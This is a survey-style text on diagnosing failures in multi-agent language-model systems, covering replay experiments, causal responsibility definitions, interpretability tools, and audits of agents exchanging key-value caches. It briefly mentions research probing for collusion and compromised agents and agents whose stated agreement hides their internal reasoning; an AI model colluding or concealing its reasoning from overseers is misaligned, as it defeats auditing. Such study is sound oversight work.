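| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
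| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On mathematics problems, with a different agent framework, 49 per cent of replays succeeded.

DoVer counts a hypothesis as confirmed if at least two of its three replays succeed. If the agents carried out the edit in at least two replays but the hypothesis was not confirmed, it is partly confirmed if they made progress and refuted if they made little or none. The rest are inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the edited instruction. DoVer confirmed or refuted between 29 and 59 per cent of its hypotheses, depending on the tasks.

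Some of these verdicts are easy to accept. One hypothesis was that WebSurfer had failed to find a file, so the edit told it to open that file. WebSurfer had already opened the file, and the replays failed again. In an inconclusive case, the edit told WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of a page, but WebSurfer had no tool for doing so. After the team added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three tasks that had been inconclusive.

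The main weakness is that Ma and colleagues report no unedited replays from the same points, so we can't tell how many of the successes needed the edit. They compared DoVer with two methods in which the system criticises its own answer, and neither solved any of 26 failed GAIA tasks. This suggests a second chance alone rarely helped. But those methods started from the end of a run, where the agents had less opportunity to try a different approach.

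### SymTrace's recordings

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a system that succeeds on a later attempt has corrected its mistake or merely had a luckier run. To find out, they built SymTrace, which can exactly restore the history before a chosen step.

While a system runs, SymTrace saves each request to a model or tool, the response, the order of events, and which events depended on others. For a replay, it restarts the system from the original task and intercepts each request. If the request matches the saved one in position and content, SymTrace returns the saved response instead of calling the model or tool. Otherwise, the replay stops.

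At the chosen step, SymTrace adds any edit to the request and sends it to the live model. All later calls are live as well, so the other agents can respond to the change. (Replay pairing, by contrast, kept the later actions fixed because it measured only how much influence a plan still had.)

In the battery run, SymTrace could rebuild the first three steps word for word and then let the datasheet reader choose again. But it can't recreate changes made outside the system. If A had saved the prices in an online spreadsheet, SymTrace would return the old message confirming the save without creating the spreadsheet again, so an agent that later tried to open it would find nothing. Luan and colleagues did not exclude runs with this problem from their study.

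They also built a dataset called SymFail. Three agent frameworks attempted 200 web tasks each, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. Three people independently marked the earliest step at which someone could usefully intervene, and a fourth made the final decision. The first three all chose the same step in 74 per cent of runs. The labels describe symptoms, such as a repeated action or an unresolved error, and the researchers do not claim that the labels identify root causes.

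### A different failure is not a repair

Luan and colleagues first measured how often a failure came back without a repair. They reran each failed task three times from the beginning, and three times with SymTrace restoring everything before the labelled step. The same failure returned in 67.97 per cent of the full reruns and 80.78 per cent of the replays.

A replay can still differ from the original run because the labelled step and everything after it run live. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the replay because it had received too many requests. In 71 per cent of cases, SymTrace had only two or three steps to restore. With nine or more steps to restore, its advantage over a full rerun grew to about 26 percentage points. A language model judged whether the failures matched. An audit of 72 of its judgements found five clear errors, and in all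 five the model had missed a match.

Most of the reruns that did not reproduce the failure must have failed in some new way. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave each task up to three fresh attempts, and at least one attempt produced an accepted answer for only 6.90 per cent of the failures.

In the battery run, the investigator would have to check three things.

| Result of the replay | Correct answer? | Same failure? | Datasheet mistake repaired? |
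|---|---|---|---|
| The reader opens the wrong datasheet again and the system answers X | No | Yes | No |
| The reader can't open any datasheet and the system gives up | No | No | No |
| The reader opens the wrong datasheet, but the orchestrator guesses Y | Yes | No | No |
| The reader opens the right datasheet and the system answers Y | Yes | No | Yes |

SymFail contains an example of a lucky guess. The agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but they couldn't extract the weather records. In one rerun, they still lacked the records but gave the correct answer, 30 per cent, and said they had relied on general patterns.

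Successful runs can also fail by chance when repeated. When the researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 repeats failed, even though they had set the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to minimise random variation.

They then compared several ways of repairing the 536 failures.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again without guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
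| Start again and reflect on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again with general criticism of the answer | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to a random step and give general advice | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last step and give general advice | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a suspicious step and describe its symptoms | 1 | 20.15% |

In the last method, a set of rules and a language model checked each step for symptoms. Once a step seemed suspicious enough, SymTrace replayed the run to that point and told the agent what was wrong. A run counted as "repaired" whenever the benchmark accepted the new answer, so the repaired runs could include guesses like the one about Chicago.

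Reflection and criticism did no better than starting again, which supports the view that such methods succeed largely by chance. The result for suspicious steps is harder to interpret because both the step and the advice differed from those in the other replays. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the two separately. A replay with general advice at a suspicious step would have been a useful comparison.

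The full, unguided reruns may also have been a weak comparison. The paper counts 1,021 model or tool calls across all of them. If every unsuccessful case used its three attempts, there were at least 1,534 attempts, with only about two calls for every three of them. A multi-agent system can't complete a web task without calling a model, so either the count is incomplete or many attempts ended almost immediately. If they ended early, 6.90 per cent understates what a proper second attempt could achieve.

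### A replay test on the battery run

Suppose an investigator suspects that the datasheet reader opened the wrong sheet because B's instruction did not mention the model number. The investigator restores the run to just before the reader starts. Half of the replays use the original instruction, and the other half add a requirement to check that the model number matches the question. The results below are invented.

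| Version | Replays | Correct answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Edited | 20 | 9 | 45% |

The difference is 30 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much such a difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.137

An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.137 ≈ 0.03 to 0.57

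The edit probably helped, but the improvement could be anywhere from 3 to 57 points. This interval is a rough approximation because there were so few runs. Fisher's exact test, which is stricter, gives a p-value of 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a cautious investigator would collect more runs. With 100 replays of each version and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 18 to 42 points.

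One successful edited replay would have shown only that the system could succeed after the edit, and the unedited system also succeeds 15 per cent of the time. If the true success rates are 15 per cent without the edit and 45 per cent with it, a success is three times as likely with the edit as without it, so a single success is weak evidence that the edit helped. A single failure would be even weaker evidence that it didn't, since the edited system would fail in 55 per cent of runs and the unedited one in 85 per cent.

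DoVer's rule of two successes in three replays is better, but still rough. At these rates, it would confirm a useless edit about 6 per cent of the time and a useful one only 43 per cent of the time. It would confirm useless edits much less often on tasks so hard that the system almost never solves them by chance.

The unedited replays also have to start at the same step as the edited ones. In a full rerun, the orchestrator might divide the task differently, so comparing the edited replays with full reruns would mix the effect of that difference with the effect of the instruction.

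### What would have happened in the original run?

Even thousands of replays would not fully settle what the edit would have done in the original run. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) explains why by writing an agent's action as A = g(I, U), where I is the information available to the agent and U is chance. A true counterfactual changes the instruction but keeps the original run's U, while a replay draws a new U.

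Suppose each run draws a single number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and the unedited battery system succeeds when U is below 0.15. The original run failed, so its U was at least 0.15. The edited system succeeds 45 per cent of the time, but several rules relating U to success could produce this rate.

| When the edited system succeeds | Chance that the edit would have rescued the failed run |
|---|---|
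| When U is below 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.85 ≈ 35% |
| When a new, unrelated draw is below 0.45 | 45% |
| When U is above 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53% |

All three rules predict the same success rates in replays, so replays can't show which is correct. An investigator who controls the model's sampling could save and reuse its random numbers, but the result would still depend on how the code turns those numbers into words. Replays therefore support the general claim that the edit makes success more likely from this history better than they support a claim about the one run that failed.

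### When two mistakes are each enough

A test with one edit can also miss a real cause. Suppose both of B's readers had reported 200 cycles for Y, and B always uses the lower figure to be cautious. If only one report is corrected, B still uses the 200 from the other, so by the but-for test neither report caused the failure. DoVer would probably record two refuted hypotheses, even though correcting both reports would fix the calculation.

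Philosophers have long discussed such cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle instead, so her throw fails the but-for test. Most people would still say that she broke it. In a multi-agent system, Billy could be a backup agent that would have made the same mistake.

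Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with this by applying the but-for test while holding other facts fixed. They called the result an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event instead of a general tendency such as "smoking causes cancer". In Halpern's 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. With some set of other facts held as they actually were, changing X to another value would have prevented the outcome.
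3. No smaller part of X would satisfy the second condition.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. With that fact held fixed, the bottle would have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw is a cause. Holding facts fixed doesn't help with the two readers, because the other reader did report 200. The smallest change that alters the outcome is to correct both reports, so the two together are the cause and each is part of it. The original definition from 2001 also allowed changes to other facts. It would count each report as a cause by itself, because each becomes decisive once the other is correct.

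Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, used the 2001 definition to measure how close an event was to being decisive. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (k + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so the degree is 1/6.

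The table applies this to the two versions of the battery run. It assumes that each correction works every time.

| Battery run | Corrections that work alone | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Original: wrong datasheet, then a plan to compare only prices | Either | 1 for each mistake |
| Changed: both readers report 200 cycles | Neither | 1/2 for each report |

The degrees in the first row add up to 2 because, unlike Shapley values, they are not shares of a fixed total. If two different edits each repair a run, both of the mistakes they correct can be fully responsible for its failure.

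Chockler and Halpern separate blame from responsibility because blame depends on what an agent knew or should have known. In their example, one rifle in a ten-person firing squad has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The degree of responsibility is 1 for the person with that rifle and 0 for the others, but the degree of blame is 1/10 for all ten. In the battery run, the datasheet reader could see the model number and the agents above it could not, so it would deserve more blame than an agent that only passed on the reported figure.

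### Later agents would have acted differently

Holding facts fixed can misidentify causes when one agent reacts to another. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chose the water, so the assassin poisoned the wine and the victim died. With the assassin's choice held fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so Halpern's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

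Their own definition accounts for what each agent knew when it acted, so under it only the assassin's choice is a cause in this example. DoVer and SymTrace avoid the same mistake because the agents that act after the edit run live and can change course. An investigator who corrected the datasheet but kept the orchestrator's later plan fixed would test a situation that would probably never occur, because the orchestrator would have had little reason to re-plan if the cost for Y had been plausible.

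Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested definitions of cause on a card game in which the agents took 12 actions in total. Under Halpern's definition, most games had at least 13 actual causes, because a cause can combine several actions. Correcting for problems like the one with the bodyguard could also change the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total changes ranged from 50 to 112 per cent, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility. Looking for a single "decisive step" may therefore be unrealistic even when all the system's rules are known.

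They found another problem with the degree of responsibility. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink, but would have poisoned it later if he hadn't done it then. Preventing the death takes two changes, so the assassin's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2. An agent that would repeat its mistake therefore looks less responsible than one that would make it only once. Their alternative ignores additional changes when the same agent would be responsible for them. It also averages over all the causes in which an agent takes part, instead of using only the one that gives the highest degree.

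The number of replays needed to test every combination of mistakes grows quickly with the length of the run, as it does with Shapley values. For a run with ten steps, replaying each combination 20 times would take more than 20,000 runs. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to look for causes more efficiently.

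An investigator may also want to know how a change altered the outcome. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI assistant who treated a patient with sepsis unsuccessfully. They estimated that the treatment would have had an 82 per cent chance of success if the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10. About 37 percentage points of this came from how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and about 45 from the override's direct effect on the patient's condition.

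In the battery run, the right datasheet would similarly give C the correct number and remove the orchestrator's reason to re-plan. But the sepsis calculation relied on a complete causal model and an assumption about chance similar to the first rule in the table above. Nobody has such a causal model for a typical system of language models. The same study included a language model that planned for two other agents, but only in a simple grid world.

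### Why a repair can miss the original mistake

An edit can make a replay succeed without correcting the mistake that started the failure. If we changed step 9 so that the orchestrator ordered a check of Y's datasheet, the battery system would probably answer Y, even though the reader had still opened the wrong sheet at step 4. The successful replay would show that the orchestrator could have recovered, which is useful to its developer, but it would not show where the false number came from.

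An edit may also add something missing from the original run. In the NASA task, DoVer instructed WebSurfer to search the archive by date and keyword instead of scrolling, and the system found the answer. The replay shows that this strategy works, but other strategies might have worked too. The model that wrote DoVer's edits also had access to the correct answer, which the agents did not have in the original run. Its prompt prohibited revealing the answer, but the model could still use it to choose a search that leads there.

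Any new instruction might also make an agent more careful, whatever its content. An investigator could test this in the battery run with a third version that adds a general sentence, such as "please work carefully", to B's instruction. If that version succeeded in 8 of 20 replays, compared with 9 for the version with the instruction to check the model number, the specific content of that instruction would explain little of its success.

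To test the datasheet itself, the investigator would keep every instruction the same and replace only the wrong sheet with the right one. If success then rose from 15 to 90 per cent, the wrong sheet made failure more likely. The investigator would still not know why the reader had opened the wrong sheet, because that choice happened inside a single model call.

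## Can tools that read a model's internals follow reasoning across agents?

The datasheet reader chose the wrong sheet inside one model call, and a log shows only that call's input and output. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model computes its output from its input. Researchers do this by reading or changing the model's activations. They developed most of their methods on single models, so the methods may not be able to follow an influence from one agent to another.

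### What each tool covers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers transform the numbers for each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. One trip through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes.

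| Tool | How it works | What it can show | Usual span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A classifier learns to predict a label from activations | The activations contain certain information | One layer at one token |
| Sparse autoencoder | A second network rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features | Which features are active | One layer at one token |
| Activation patching | Researchers copy activations from one run into another | Those activations affect the output | One forward pass |
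| Attribution graph | Researchers estimate how active features influence one another and the output | A possible route from the input to the output | One prompt and one output token |

A probe can find information that the model does not use. In the belief-action study, for example, edits to activations that a probe could read rarely produced the intended move. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It approximates a list of activations as

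x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each *d* is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and each *f* is the strength of that feature. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is active and give it a label such as "search box".

Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect a model's answer. Changing "Eiffel Tower" to "Colosseum" in a question about location changes the answer from Paris to Rome. Researchers can then copy activations from the first run into the second, a few at a time, to see which ones bring back "Paris". An attribution graph joins many such influences into a chain, but it describes a simplified copy of the model, so researchers have to check its links in the real one.

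With enough repeated measurements, these tools can also follow a long stretch of reasoning in one context. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026) tracked how a model internally represented a repeated game as it reasoned. The model revised this representation along the way, but rarely recovered after committing too early to a wrong belief.

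### Unspoken steps inside one model

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a way to read steps that a model never writes down, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens turns activations into a ranked list of words. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t*, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in one affects the other, and E averages it over many positions in 1,000 texts. The lens is then

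lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )

where norm rescales the numbers, W_U is the model's own table for turning activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those that such activations generally make the model more likely to write, either now or later.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider" at the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer became 6. On 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the matching new answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step also took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the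 model used the animal to find the number of legs.

The lens can also reveal a plan. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," it showed "fight" before the model wrote any of the second line, which then ended in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit also altered the word before the rhyme. This is good evidence of planning within one model, although choosing a rhyme is far simpler than dividing a goal among sub-agents.

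However, the lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and the part of the activations it describes never accounts for more than 10 per cent of their variance. Swapping concepts can also change the model's output on one task but not on another that depends on the same fact. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model worked with a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

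In the battery run, the lens might show "datasheet" while the orchestrator was writing its plan to compare prices. An investigator could then swap the word for another and see whether the plan changed. If the word didn't appear, the orchestrator might still have considered checking the datasheet, but in a form the lens cannot read.

### Following one influence across a message

When the datasheet reader told B that Y lasts 200 cycles, the influence passed through four stages:

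1. The reader's activations gave each possible next token a probability.
2. The software running the model picked a token and repeated this until the report was complete.
3. The harness copied the report into B's context.
4. B's model split the text into tokens and computed new activations from them.

One attribution graph could suggest why "200" was a likely token at stage 1, and another could suggest how "200" affected B after stage 4. No single graph covers both computations, because the agents pass each other only the chosen tokens. A small change in the reader's activations has no effect on B unless it changes a token.

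It is also a useful place to cut the system in two. Let h_R be the reader's activations, *m* the message, c_B everything else in B's context, and h_B B's activations. If text is the only channel, then

p(h_B | m, c_B, h_R) = p(h_B | m, c_B)

Once we know the message and the rest of B's context, the reader's activations give no further information about B's. An investigator can change the message and study B's response without access to the reader's internals. The equation is also a reason to be careful with probes. Two copies of one model that read the same question may have similar activations even if neither has influenced the other, so finding the same concept in both is not evidence that a message carried it.

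Within a single agent, a step can depend on activations from earlier steps as well as on the text. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), researchers trained models to write down a running state, such as a value that changes with each operation, then edited the activations for one written state without changing the visible text. The models applied the next operation to the edited state, not the written one. A separate agent that received only the text would have started from the written state.

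The reader's message contains everything it passes on to B, but how B interprets that message also depends on B's model and context. When the reader wrote "200 cycles", it had the standby battery's datasheet in its context, while B had only the claim about Y. A different model in B's place, or the same model prompted to question unusual figures, might have asked for the source. An investigator has to examine B to learn how it understood the sentence.

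*Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) describes a method for following reasoning across agents. Keeping the task and earlier conversation fixed, researchers rerun a message and measure how it changes the log probability of each answer the receiver could give. They then replace selected activations in the receiver to see whether these alone reproduce the change. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) uses attention knockout, which blocks a receiver's attention to another agent's message. Some newer models combine attention with recurrent layers, which can carry information forward even when attention is blocked, so the researchers also tested whether influence could pass through those layers.

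A message can also hide much of what the sender computed. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni (2026) had scripted agents unanimously give a wrong answer to a question with an unspoken middle step, like the spider in the earlier example. When the tested agent gave in and repeated their answer, the Jacobian lens still found its original middle step. This happened in all four models, even when Ni hid the agent's earlier answer from it. "Dissent" may be too strong a word, because a model can compute the middle step by rereading the question, without disagreeing with anyone. But the result shows that agreement in text is weak evidence of agreement in the computation behind it.

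### Practical obstacles

These methods are much harder to use in a working system than in a laboratory. If the orchestrator and B run on different models, their activations have different lengths and coordinates. A probe trained on one model won't work on the other, and activations can't be copied directly between them.

Many orchestrators also run on closed models, whose developers provide text but not activations. Anthropic could apply the Jacobian lens to Claude because it owns the weights. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), outsiders can use the published code, and there is a demonstration on open-weight models. In a system that mixes open and closed models, an outside investigator could therefore examine the internals of only the open-weight agents.

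Parallel calls also increase the amount of data an investigator has to store and examine. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, stored at two bytes each, produces about 1.3 megabytes of residual-stream activations per token. A call of 10,000 tokens produces 13 gigabytes, and 100 such calls produce 1.3 terabytes. With open weights, an investigator can rerun the model on the recorded text instead of storing the activations, but only if the log has each call's exact input. The investigator must also decide which of the 100 calls to examine, and a fault may depend on several reports that reached the orchestrator together.

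If the harness summarises old context, it usually does so with another model call, which adds another break in the trace. Patching the orchestrator's activations could show that the orchestrator relied on a phrase in the summary, but not which of the deleted messages the phrase came from. The investigator would need a provenance record for that.

### A test on web agents

Even a single agent is hard to explain in realistic conditions. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies one common failure, in which a web agent tries to use a page element that does not exist. For example, on the website of the car dealer CarMax, the agent tried to type into a search box that was not on the page.

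Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct performed tasks on live websites, with up to ten actions per task, and received a list of available actions at every step. An action counted as hallucinated if it was not on the list. The model took 2,071 actions across 300 runs, and 32.6 per cent of them were hallucinated. Many of these referred to elements such as "Search" or "Explore", as if the model had chosen a strategy before checking that the page allowed it.

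A probe could often predict the failure before the model wrote anything. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning it would score a random hallucinated action above a random valid one 80 per cent of the time. The researchers also steered the model by shifting its activations along a probe's direction as it began to name the page element. This corrected up to 85 per cent of hallucinated actions but turned 7 per cent of valid ones into hallucinations. If those rates held for the whole dataset, hallucinations would fall from about 33 to 10 in every 100 actions. A corrected action would name an element that exists on the page, though it might not be the right one for the task.

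The success of steering didn't lead to an explanation, as the other tests show:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the action list from JSON, a data format, to a numbered list | The probe predicted much less well, and steering lost much of its effect |
| Strengthen or weaken selected groups of attention heads and feed-forward layers | The best combination corrected 8.9% of hallucinations and broke 2.4% of valid actions |
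| Add noise to the activations for the action list | The list influenced the choice, but the researchers could not tell which of its properties mattered |
| Remove the valid action the agent had chosen | The agent hallucinated in only 38% of cases, and the two runs diverged after one step |
| Apply an existing sparse autoencoder | The features that differed most had no clear connection with the failure |

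In the test with noise, the input that mattered also varied from step to step, because in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same page element before and could recover its name from the history. Live websites also make patching difficult, because it needs two runs that differ in only one respect, and two visits to a live website differ in many.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that current tools can detect an agent's decision and change it, but cannot explain how the agent made it. Their evidence supports this only for one fairly small model and one type of failure. A larger model might behave differently, and a sparse autoencoder trained on records of agents at work might find more useful features than one trained on ordinary text. Aghzal and colleagues call for test environments in which researchers know the true cause of each failure, because otherwise nobody can check a proposed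 explanation.

### The programme of Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht

In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) want to use these tools on whole groups of agents to address harmful group behaviour. Examples include "toxic agreement", in which agents repeat and strengthen each other's harmful statements, and groupthink, in which pressure to conform overrides good evidence. Their position paper proposes a three-part programme.

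- Evaluation: measure behaviour in individual agents, in their interactions and in the whole system.
- Explanation: use patching and circuit analysis to find the components that cause a failure, and record the evidence on a "mechanism card" with testable predictions and suggested repairs.
- Intervention: choose the smallest component that could fix the problem, test the fix by steering activations, make it permanent by training a small number of parameters, and then check for side effects.

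The paper gives a hypothetical example in which two agents discuss whether to exclude a group of people from a forum. An attention head in one agent copies the other's last harmful word, and the agents decide to exclude the group. When steering weakens the copying, they no longer reach that decision. The paper reports no experiments.

Other researchers have since tested parts of the programme, mostly those concerned with explanation. The studies of echo chambers and persuasion trace the effects of messages inside the agent that receives them. *Who Convinced Whom?* also cites work that traced peer pressure to a group of middle layers, and studies that used probes to look for collusion, compromised agents and coalitions. For intervention, *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) explores steering to keep agents within their assigned roles. Nobody appears to have taken one failure through the whole sequence,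 from evaluation to a mechanism card to a repair that works in the full system.

The web-agent study gives some reason to doubt that the sequence will work as planned. Lee and colleagues expect to find a small set of responsible components, but adjusting selected components corrected few of the web agent's mistakes. They also describe steering as potentially more robust than prompting, but a new list format weakened steering's effect on the web agent. The copying head they imagine is an easier target because copying a word from a message is a narrow operation in one model. An orchestrator's decision about how to divide a task may have no such component.

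### Agents that pass internal states

The text boundary disappears if agents exchange activations instead. Most systems of this kind use the key-value cache. At each layer, a model computes a key and a value for every token and stores them. When it processes a later token, each attention head calculates

softmax( qKᵀ / √d ) V

where *q* is a query computed from the current token, K and V contain the stored keys and values, and *d* is the length of a key. The comparison of *q* with the keys determines how much of each value the head takes in.

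In the LatentMAS system, the agents are copies of one model working in sequence. The harness places the sender's cache in front of the receiver's at every layer, so the receiver can attend to the sender's stored computation as if it were part of its own context. The sender can also reason by feeding its last-layer activations back into itself without choosing any words. C2C instead uses a trained converter to pass a cache between different models, while KVComm passes only selected layers of the cache.

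LatentMAS's developers reported an average gain of 2.8 per cent over a text-based version and credited it to the "latent thoughts" in the cache. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, checked this in August 2026 by replacing the cache just before it reached the receiver. Their main measure was the pairing effect:

τ = E[ Y | do(C = Cᵢ) ] − E[ Y | do(C = C_π(i)) ]

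Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Cᵢ is the cache for the current question, and C_π(i) is the cache for another question in the same batch. "Do" means the researchers set the cache themselves. Both caches are equally well formed, so a positive τ shows that the receiver used information specific to the current question.

They created two situations. In one, the sender saw four facts linking made-up names to made-up words, and the receiver had to answer a question about the facts without seeing them. In the other, the receiver could try to answer an ordinary benchmark question by itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-8B. The ordinary benchmark questions came from medical exams.

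| Cache the receiver got | Invented facts | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| From the current question | 100% | 75.2% |
| From another question | 11% | 74.8% |
| Same format, but no useful facts | 24% | not tested |
| All zeros | 2% | 60.5% |
| Random numbers with a similar distribution | not reported | 0% |

On the questions about invented facts, the cache carried information that the receiver needed. When the receiver got the wrong cache, about 64 per cent of its answers matched the facts in that cache. On the medical questions, however, a cache from another patient's case worked about as well as the right one.

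The random cache ruined the answers, so the receiver's output depended on the cache. The loss with zeros is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that any well-formed cache helps or that a block of zeros disrupts the receiver.

The same pattern appeared in arithmetic and science questions. In all seven combinations of Qwen model and benchmark, the pairing effect was statistically within 2.8 points of zero. The largest effect was 1.5 points, for the smallest model on arithmetic. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, a model from another family, the researchers found no advantage but could not establish the same limit.

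Not every channel worked, even when the receiver needed the information. On the invented facts, KVComm's receiver answered about 32 per cent of questions correctly with the right cache and 23 per cent with the wrong one. C2C's receiver scored about 23 per cent with either. Cheng and colleagues tested one released configuration of C2C and their own adaptation of KVComm, so other versions could do better.

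*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) separately audited LatentMAS and compared its messages with no message. On hard mathematics problems, the message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points, but a message from a different problem still raised it by 8.3. On easier arithmetic, the total effect was −1 point, which combined a loss of 6.2 from receiving any such message with a gain of 5.2 from receiving the right one. Both of these effects changed sign in the larger Qwen3-8B. Each test had only 40 to 100 questions, so these figures are much less certain than those of Cheng and colleagues. Still, both audits show that a higher score is poor evidence that agents are exchanging useful thoughts.

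### What disappears from the record

If the datasheet reader had passed B its cache instead of a sentence, B could have noticed that the sheet belonged to a standby battery, because the cache would cover the whole datasheet, including the model number that the reader left out of its report. But the log would be less useful to the investigator, because it would contain a large block of numbers instead of "Y lasts 200 cycles".

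An investigator could still run some tests, such as replacing the cache with one from the correct datasheet and checking whether C then calculated $0.14, much as Cheng and colleagues swapped caches between questions. But nobody could read the message to decide whether to test it, correct one figure in it by hand, or compare its claim with the source. A tool like the Jacobian lens might recover some of the content, but researchers would have to adapt it because it reads the residual stream rather than keys and values.

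A harness could also deliver the wrong cache by mistake. The receiver would probably answer from it, as it did in most of the mismatched trials, and no sentence in the log would look wrong. To make the mistake traceable, the harness would have to record which call produced each cache, which call received it, and the text the sender had read.

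## Is a group's reasoning more than the sum of its agents'?

Zhu and colleagues call the reasoning of multi-agent systems emergent. This can mean that no developer wrote the behaviour in advance, that it surprises an observer, or that nobody could predict it from the parts considered separately.

In the battery run, a model came up with the plan to compare purchase prices, which no developer had written in advance. Whether the run is surprising depends on the observer. A user who asked for the cost per kilowatt-hour might not expect the answer X, but a developer who had often seen orchestrators simplify a task after a setback might expect it.

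Almost all of the behaviour in this run can be predicted from the separate parts. C's figure of $2.50 for battery Y depended on both the price and the cycle life, but anyone with those two numbers can do the division. The final answer required even less information, because under the new plan it followed from A's prices alone. To find stronger cases, researchers measure how much the parts reveal separately and how much they reveal together.

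### Two agents with one bit each

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For two variables X and Y,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values, and p(x, y) is the probability that *x* and *y* occur together. The result is zero only if the variables are independent.

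Suppose two agents each hold a random bit, 0 or 1. The outcome is the exclusive-or of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| Agent 1's bit | Agent 2's bit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether agent 1 holds 0 or 1, the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each combination of agent 1's bit and the outcome has a probability of 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so every logarithm in the formula is zero. Agent 1's bit therefore gives 0 bits of information about the outcome, and so does agent 2's. Together, the two agents' bits determine the outcome, which gives 1 bit of information. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, compare this to sending an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it, because neither letter reveals the message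 by itself.

Mutual information alone can't separate this case from others in which the pair also gives 1 bit. Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010 to do so. It splits what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

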